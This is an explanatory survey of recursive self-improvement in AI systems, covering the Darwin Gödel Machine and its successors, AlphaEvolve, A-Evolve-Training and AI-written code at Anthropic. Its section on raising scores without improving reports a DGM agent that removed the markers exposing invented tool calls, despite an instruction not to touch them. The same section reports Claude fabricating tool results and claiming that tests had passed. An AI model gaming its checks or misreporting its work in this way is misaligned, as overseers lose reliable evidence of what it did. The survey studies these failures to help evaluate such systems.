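An improver can make better use of GPT-4, but it can't make GPT-4 more capable. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare such a system to a craftsman who can improve the workshop but not his own hands. Suppose the model sets a ceiling *B* on the quality of the system's work. If quality starts at *V*₀ and round *t* adds ηₜ, then

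η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀.

If quality starts at 0.60 and cannot exceed 0.90, at most 30 rounds can add 0.01 or more, however good the improver gets.

With a reliable scorer and unlimited attempts, even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce an excellent improver. A frozen model therefore limits only what a system can achieve in a realistic number of attempts, and nobody can calculate that limit in advance. GPT-3.5's failure suggests that it can be low. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a strong model that designed its own improvement process beat fixed procedures, while a medium-strength model did worse than them.

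Running more copies of one model doesn't remove the limit, because the copies tend to fail on the same problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents, based on two Claude models, on 55 programming problems. There was at least one problem that no agent solved, and 23 that most agents failed to solve.

Progress below the ceiling needn't be slow or steady. An agent might write a tool for testing its code in isolation, which would let it check changes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that such additions could keep expanding what a frozen model can do for a while, so safety auditors who look only for retraining could miss a jump in capability. They propose testing this by keeping the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but haven't run the experiment.

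A harness can also exceed its model's ability if something more capable writes it. In one case that Ding and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The harness succeeded on every household-planning task in the search set without calling the small model, because Opus had written rules for those tasks into the code. STOP had no such help, because each improver used the same model that had proposed it.

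People now use the term more loosely than STOP's creators did. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) says "recursive self-improvement" is now a label for software agents that revise their harness while the model stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly improved its own improvement mechanism. STOP is a borderline case because its improvement mechanism consisted of an improver and GPT-4, and only the improver got better.

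Removing the limit requires changing the model too. In each round, *HELIX* (2026) tries many harnesses with the current model, then uses their successes and failures to update the model for the next round. Most of STOP's successors have kept the model frozen and let the agent rewrite more of the code around it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can rewrite its whole code repository.

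## The Darwin Gödel Machine and later agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent and produces a family tree of rewritten versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evaluated these versions with programming tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Each agent is a repository of Python code around a frozen language model. The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The second tool could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

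### How an agent produces a new version

Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. At each iteration the DGM picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + exp[−10(α − 0.5)]) × 1/(1 + *n*).

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent because no working agent has been built from it yet.

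OpenAI's o1 model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent receives this as a feature request and implements it in a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200. No one has to approve changes during the run, so the loop is closed, although people chose the tests.

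Agent 24 could replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and many later versions descended from it. Other versions attempted each task several times and used another model call to pick the best attempt, which raises scores partly through extra computation. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would not have found that agent.

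### Scores, cost and transfer

The researchers ran the DGM for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14% to 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes tasks that hadn't guided the search, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

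Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tried the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
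| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. Its gains with the two Claude models were little more than one percentage point, which is weak evidence of generality, though the researchers present them as support for it. The Polyglot run had used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to attempt the tasks. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original harness gave 32.0%, more than the whole evolutionary run achieved.

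### What the ablations show

An ablation repeats an experiment with one component removed. In one ablation, the starting agent did all the editing, so later agents could get better at the tasks but never made the improvements themselves. Another had no archive, and each working version replaced the one before. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
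|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The evidence for second-order improvement is the gap of about ten points between the top two rows on each benchmark. A fixed improver produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench before its progress tapered off, and letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. However, the full run cost more than twice as much as either of the first two ablations, even though the runs had equal numbers of iterations.

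Removing the archive hurt performance more, even though the agents were still editing themselves. On Polyglot they made no progress, because one bad rewrite made every later rewrite harder. This result is evidence about the search rather than about second-order improvement. Agents that can rewrite themselves may still fail to improve if they can't go back to an earlier version.

The version that always chose the best parent resembles the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison published in 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best SICA agent so far becomes the improver. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes a change, and another writes the code. Gong and colleagues point out that SICA's higher benchmark scores don't establish whether it is recursive, which depends on how its changes affect later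 updates.

Gödel Agent, by Xunjian Yin and colleagues, edits itself more directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it replaces parts of its own program while running, a technique called monkey patching. It can therefore change the procedure it uses to edit itself. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues objected that getting better at Gödel Agent's tasks didn't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. They chose coding for the DGM because editing one's own code is itself a coding task.

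### When a good coder is a poor ancestor

The DGM therefore uses coding skill as a stand-in for skill at self-improvement. This is reasonable for carrying out a change, but deciding *what* to change is a different task. In the DGM, o1 made that decision, using a prompt that the researchers had written and no agent could edit. The researchers also fixed the rules for choosing parents, keeping agents and scoring them, partly because they thought that evolving these rules could take exponentially more computation.

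*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be. For each agent in a finished family tree, the paper compared the score that had guided the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the DGM, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Higher-scoring agents tended to have better descendants, but the relationship was weak, and some high-scoring agents had no strong descendants.

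Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges a parent by its clade, biologists' word for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up all the tests that members of the clade have passed and divides by all the tests they have taken. Suppose two agents have each taken 20 tests and their descendants have taken 40:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
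| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 9 of 40 | 21/60 = 35% |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 25 of 40 | 33/60 = 55% |

A search guided by each agent's own score would favour A, but the HGM favours B. It still gives A some chance of being chosen, especially early on, because these estimates come from few tests. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak agent after a few failures. With a budget of 800 tests, it creates only about 55 agents.

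The clade estimate's correlation with descendants' success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the tests most directly tied to the result they were predicting. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the HGM's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM.

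SICA, the DGM and the HGM all started from the same agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA reached 30, the DGM 32 and the HGM 34. The HGM beat the DGM by only two tasks, but it used 517 hours of processor time to the DGM's 1,231. In a longer run on all of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM produced an agent that also improved on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, from 34.8% to 40.1%. A leading human-designed agent using the same model scored 39.6% on those tasks.

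Wang and colleagues prove that an exact measure of a clade's future success would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. They assume that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove much of what made the original machine hard to build.

The clade estimate is also an imperfect measure of improvement ability, because children inherit their parent's code. An agent with a good file-editing tool passes it on, so its descendants may score well even if the agent is no better at choosing or making changes. To separate these effects, researchers have to give different improvers the same program to work on.

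### Making the improver editable

In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed step that told the DGM's agents what to improve. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent received little more than where to find the code and past results, the number of iterations left, and permission to change anything.

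On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the DGM's gain. The editable improver was more useful outside coding, on tasks such as predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
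| DGM customised by hand for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These are median scores on test tasks not used in the search. Hyperagents did not score significantly higher than the hand-customised DGM, but they did the customising themselves. The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, not because the underlying model couldn't judge papers.

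Zhang, Zhao and colleagues defined improvement@*k* to measure improvement ability separately. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to *k* new task agents, choose the one that does best on validation tasks, and record how much its test score exceeds the starting agent's. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

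| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so this is much better evidence of second-order improvement than a rising benchmark score. The evolved meta agents had written code to track performance across generations and kept notes for later rewrites. In one note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh on papers, while generation 64 was more balanced, and recommended combining them. Agents from the hand-customised DGM showed no such transfer, and their median improvement was zero.

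The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the starting grader also scored zero for answering in the wrong format. An improver that had learned to check the format first could gain a lot from that alone. A human-designed grader scored 0.670, so a capable model may have needed only modest help to reach 0.630.

In a longer test of 200 iterations, in which the meta agent could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have given the transferred hyperagents a head start, but there is no clear evidence that they ended up better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. People still set the tasks, the underlying model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

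### Comparing an old improver with a new one

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test," in which researchers give an old and a new improver the same starting system and budget.

One of their examples shows why the starting system matters. Systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's, perhaps because B needs only a simple formatting fix. If an old improver works on A and a new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled. The DGM's ablation has this weakness because the frozen improver and the changing ones worked on different agents.

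Swap tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets. The meta-agent transfer in *Hyperagents* comes close to such a test, since different improvers started with the same task agent and had the same number of iterations. But *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that equal numbers of generations don't guarantee equal resource use, because some candidates take longer to run.

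*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports a clearer case. Its system has an extra layer that rewrites the improver. After one round of improvement, the researchers made two copies of the resulting system and ran the original improver on one and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same budget and hidden test tasks. The rewritten improver added an average of 7.2 points across four benchmarks, compared with 4.9 for the original.

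This is second-order improvement, but it didn't lead to lasting acceleration. In a comparison over five rounds, rewriting the improver raised the average gain in rounds two to five from 2.5 to 3.8 points. Progress still levelled off, but in round five instead of round four.

### Raising the score without improving

All these systems keep or build on whatever scores well, so they can also select for ways to fool the evaluator. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example when they used the DGM to try to fix one of Claude's faults. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its result as plain text, for instance reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

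To catch invented tool calls, the researchers' code added special markers to the record of every real call. If the markers later appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was probably imitating a call. One agent reduced the problem by filtering out invented results, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two rewrites in its lineage by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Claude could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

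The agents in this experiment could not see the checking code, and they gamed the score more often when it was visible to them. EURISKO's H59 had done something similar by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. Selection favours anything that raises the score, so neither case requires an intent to cheat.

Scores can also rise through luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop in which no proposed change makes any difference. If the errors in the scores are independent, a loop that tries 99 changes will still accept about 4 of them on average, and the highest score will exceed the starting score by about 2.5 standard deviations. If every agent has an even chance of passing each of 60 tasks, one standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, so the apparent gain is about 16 points. Real agents take the same tests and tend to fail the same hard tasks, so the errors aren't independent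 and the effect may well be smaller. This kind of luck is unlikely to explain the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, but it could explain many smaller published gains.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) offers some evidence of how often gains survive retesting. The study ran 16 evolved agents and their starting versions through eight complete passes of the same benchmarks. Eleven evolved agents were more reliable than their starting versions and ten could solve a wider range of tasks, but three were worse on both measures.

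More testing doesn't help if the final judge shares the original judge's mistakes. In a self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same. Judges built on other models accepted many of the same wrong answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as

expected overstatement = λ × (expected rise in the judge's bias),

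where λ measures how much of the original judge's bias the final judge shares. If a system learns to write persuasive wrong answers that add 10 points to its score, and λ is 0.6, the final test still overstates its progress by 6 points. With a judge whose errors are unrelated to the original bias, such as a program that checks the answers directly, λ is zero.

Chen and colleagues found stronger self-improvement where evaluators were more reliable. Part of the explanation is that a self-improvement loop selects for high scores, which reflect both true quality and the evaluator's errors. A higher score usually means a better system only if those errors are small; otherwise, later rounds build on mistakes. Their survey cites a study in which models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency and style, and less consistently made the translations more faithful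 to the original.

Evaluator strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The best evaluators are for code and mathematics, which AI companies also train their models heavily to do, so the models may account for some of it. But the DGM's marker case shows that a weak evaluator can cause a loop to select changes that aren't improvements, even when the model and the rest of the system are capable of real progress.

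In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues evolved code reviewers alongside coding agents, so that the evaluator could improve too. Each reviewer stays fixed for a period so scores within that period are comparable. A new reviewer can then replace it by doing better on a fixed set of code changes that people or tests have already judged. After a replacement, the system discards scores that depended on the old reviewer. It can also test new reviewers on work the old one accepted, which makes it harder for agents to keep fooling reviewers with the same trick.

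This system's best agent scored 82.1% on unseen tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 75.0% for a version of the HGM with fixed evaluators. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model at its low reasoning setting. The same model in a standard harness scored 68.8% at that setting and 83.0% at the high one, so evolving the harness helped about as much as raising the reasoning setting. The system's reviewers could change, but they were chosen using a fixed set of accepted and rejected examples.

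## AlphaEvolve and A-Evolve-Training: AI that improves the training of AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine and most of its successors rewrite the code around a language model that a company has already trained. Two other systems work on the training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to train Google's Gemini models slightly faster, and Amazon's A-Evolve-Training ran the later part of a model's training for four rounds without human help.

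### Changing a harness and changing a model's training

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write an agent at version *k* as

*A*⁽ᵏ⁾ = (*M*⁽ᵏ⁾, *H*⁽ᵏ⁾; *E*⁽ᵏ⁾),

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the environment it works in. They treat the improver as a separate component.

A change to *H* takes effect the next time the agent runs, whereas a change to the training of *M* takes effect only after someone trains a model with it, which can take weeks. But a frozen model limits how well every harness built around it can perform, and a change to training can raise that limit.

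Better training can produce the same model for less money or a more capable model for the same money. A company that saves money can spend it on more training to get a more capable model, or it can keep the savings.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, divide the work so that a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?" The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

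1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes an edit by specifying the text to find and the text to replace it with.
3. Automatic evaluators run the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
4. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a varied collection as well as the highest scorers.

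The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate many ideas and a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to occasionally suggest better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

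AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts. When the researchers turned this off, it did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices, so the search was improving a small part of its own method. People wrote the rest of the system, which stayed fixed.

### A 23% speed-up and a 1% saving

Training a Gemini model involves multiplying very large matrices. The chip splits each multiplication into blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing tile sizes in one important kernel, a low-level program that carries out the multiplication.

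AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement for that rule. It timed candidates on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes collected from Google's workloads, and the researchers tested the winner on the other half. The rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel but couldn't make its results wrong.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest how small a part of training the kernel was. If it originally took a fraction *f* of the time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

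*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*f*.

For a saving of 1%, *f* has to be about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains models as large as Gemini, but it is small compared with the normal pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which reduces the computation needed for a given result by 1% roughly every three days.

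The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. Either way, the engineers could move on to other problems sooner, but neither account estimates how much extra progress this produced.

### A feedback path can be real and weak

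Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, and one of those edits sped up the training of Gemini. AlphaEvolve also works better with better models; it did noticeably worse in a test that used only a small model. AlphaEvolve's discoveries can therefore improve AlphaEvolve itself, but we can infer little from this about how large the improvement is.

Suppose each gain leads to a further gain *g* times as large. If *g* is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first, as with *k* in Yudkowsky's compiler example.

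With *g* = 0.01, the multiplier is about 1.01, so a first gain of 10 points eventually becomes 10.1. Nearly all of the extra 0.1 comes from the first pass through the loop. With *g* = 0.5, the same 10 points would become 20.

The value 0.01 is illustrative, and nobody has measured *g* for AlphaEvolve. The 1% saving in training time doesn't measure *g*, because it is the size of one gain, not of the further improvement that followed. To measure *g*, Google would have to compare what AlphaEvolve found after the saving with what it would have found without the saving.

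The true figure could be lower than 0.01. A faster kernel doesn't make Gemini any better at proposing programs, so it helps AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the saved time to train a better model or to release one sooner. The figure could also be higher, since AlphaEvolve helped in other ways, such as writing a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, some of which could go to AI research. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as "moderate" and wrote that feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took "on the order of months".

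Many small gains could still add up to a large one. Twenty separate savings of 1% would shorten training by about 18%, even if *g* were zero and engineers had to start each search from scratch. A long list of discoveries would therefore be weak evidence of strong recursion, though it would be good evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful.

### What Google has reported since

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data.

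Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in the report that AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the new chips. The 2025 paper described a more modest contribution to a TPU, a change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Other design software had also found that change. It isn't clear whether Dean meant the same circuit.

The one-year report contains no new figure for Gemini's training time, and a Google Cloud post updated in July 2026 still gives the original figures of 23% and 1%. Google may have found larger savings since and kept them private, as AI companies often do with details of their training.

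Customers have reported larger gains than Google achieved with Gemini. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to the public in July 2026, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna as saying it doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. Klarna's pipeline probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's specialists had already worked on for years. But Klarna's model doesn't propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so training that model faster doesn't improve AlphaEvolve.

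Customers still have to provide the starting program and the evaluator, and the evaluator can be hard to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can run thousands of experiments unattended, but people choose the problem, define success and decide whether to use the result.

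### Four rounds without human help

AlphaEvolve improved one component of a training process that people had designed. A-Evolve-Training could change more, including the data and the training recipe, and then train a model to test the changes. It worked on post-training, which comes after a model has learned from a huge body of general text and makes the model better at particular kinds of work.

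*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's open Nemotron model. The goal was to do well in a public NVIDIA competition of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule, such as how one string of bits turns into another.

Each round started with eight identical coding agents working in separate copies of the same workspace. One reran the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code, launched training jobs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent combined their findings into a report, and a "meta agent" used it to rewrite the search policy for the next round. This policy contained the best recipe so far, a list of dead ends, and instructions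 on what to try next.

| Round | Main approach | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining earlier gains | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Looking for gains that carry over | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system scored 0.86, which placed it eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry at the time had scored 0.87. One of the system's more surprising changes was to double the number of examples of one type of puzzle, which raised their share of the training data from 5.9% to 11.1%. According to A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the team's own account of the project, the system's operators would have expected this to hurt performance on other puzzles, but it helped.

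The difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is too small to mean much. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* mentions that the scores of repeated submissions could vary by a few points, and that one competitor came second on the public leaderboard but sixth on the private one that decided the final ranking. The system checked the public leaderboard after every round and used it to guide the next, so some of the improvement may be specific to that leaderboard, even though Shi and colleagues call their score "held-out". However, four rounds gave the system much less opportunity to overfit than thousands of submissions would have.

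The competition also allowed only small adapters, which are sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Training an adapter is real post-training, but it involves far less than building a new model.

Shi and colleagues have since run the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with. Other post-training agents work with much smaller models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) beat earlier autonomous agents on four models with about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On a coding test, the smallest model it trained scored close to the official instruction-tuned version's 68.9%.

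### When the development score stopped helping

In the first two rounds, changes that raised the internal development score also raised the leaderboard score. In round three, the agents found ways to raise the development score on equation puzzles from about 0.65, where it had been stuck, to as high as 0.82. The overall development score reached 0.93 or more, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

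The system also tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The development score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. Equation puzzles had looked like the model's main weakness, yet getting better or worse at them made little difference to the leaderboard score. The meta agent then rewrote its policy to look for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score.

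Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that an autonomous system can make discoveries as well as optimise, because it "changed what counted as evidence". That seems too strong, since the meta agent's fixed instructions, which the researchers call a constitution, already required it to trust the leaderboard over the development score and to monitor the gap between them. The agent did work out for itself which puzzles were responsible for the gap and what to try instead. That is still useful research, and a human team might take a while to notice the same things.

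It is less clear whether the new policy helped. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 in the next round, which could easily be chance, and the team has run the experiment only once. The system also needed an outside score to detect that its internal score was misleading. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such outside score when one of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed invented tool calls.

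### Whether the trained model became the trainer

The team reports no human interventions during the four rounds, but people had chosen the model and the competition beforehand. They had also written and checked the workspace, including its data pipeline, training code and evaluation code, and had written the constitution, which the meta agent could read but not edit.

People had also redesigned the system itself. In an earlier version, specialised agents for data, training and evaluation passed unfinished work to one another. This didn't work, because accidental variations built up alongside the intended changes and nobody could tell which had affected the results. So the researchers started every round from the same original workspace instead of from the previous round's winning model.

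Coding agents, not the trained model, chose and ran the experiments throughout. The search policy carried over between rounds, but the trained model did not become the next trainer or even the starting point for the next round of training.

The search policy is part of the improver, so rewriting it could in principle be second-order improvement. Comparing scores across rounds doesn't establish that it was, because the policy also contained the best recipe found so far. Although each round had eight agents and the same starting workspace, an agent in round four could score higher than one in round one just by using that recipe, without being better at finding new ones. A swap test that gave the old and new search instructions the same recipe would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the recipe.

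A-EVO Lab presents the missing step as a goal. It wants autonomous researchers to take over pre-training, post-training and harness building, with each round's output improving the next round of research. A first test would be to replace the coding agents with the 30-billion-parameter model and see whether it ran better experiments after post-training than before. It might not, because it was trained to solve logic puzzles, and planning a training run takes very different skills.

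## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In A-Evolve-Training, the model being trained did none of the training. At Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers use earlier models to help build each new one in the same line, so there is a feedback path if the company's whole research effort counts as the system. It is harder to tell how strong that path is and how much of the work people still do, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

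### Code written by Claude

The best-known evidence is Anthropic's report, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code, its coding agent, came out in February 2025. That may be an underestimate, since it includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and other software generated some of the rest. The company's leaders had put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

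A typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated what an eightfold rise might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives

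*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

where *M* is the growth in code, β is the share of time that went into coding, and *U* is the growth in a researcher's total output. The result is far below 8 because extra code is worth less when thinking and planning haven't increased with it. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work.

Faster researchers still have to share the same computers for their experiments. Kwa allows for this with a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows as labour to the power 0.55. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. A small trial in 2025 suggested about 1.83 times as many, though with a lot of uncertainty. The same formulas then give lower figures:

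| Growth in | Taking the code at face value | If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 | 4.4 |
| Researcher output | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Overall pace of research | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Even the right-hand column could be too high, because people ask AI for code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding.

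The share of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence of recursion. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, but that doesn't make them self-improving. An engineer could have Claude write all the code and still decide what to build, how to test it and whether to keep it. Claude could also write every line of its successor's training code without the successor being any better at AI research.

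### How much faster the staff think they are

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). Kwa notes that the same developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR thought developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but its newer data were only weak evidence of how much. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

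AI can speed up work by much more than it increases the value of what gets produced. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Fewer errors are valuable, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting the fixes as four years of extra output would be misleading. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey.

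Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain in labour would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

### Research with a goal that someone else has set

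Claude does best when people have already defined success. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real training speed-up, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models with each other or with a person is more informative because each starts from the same code.

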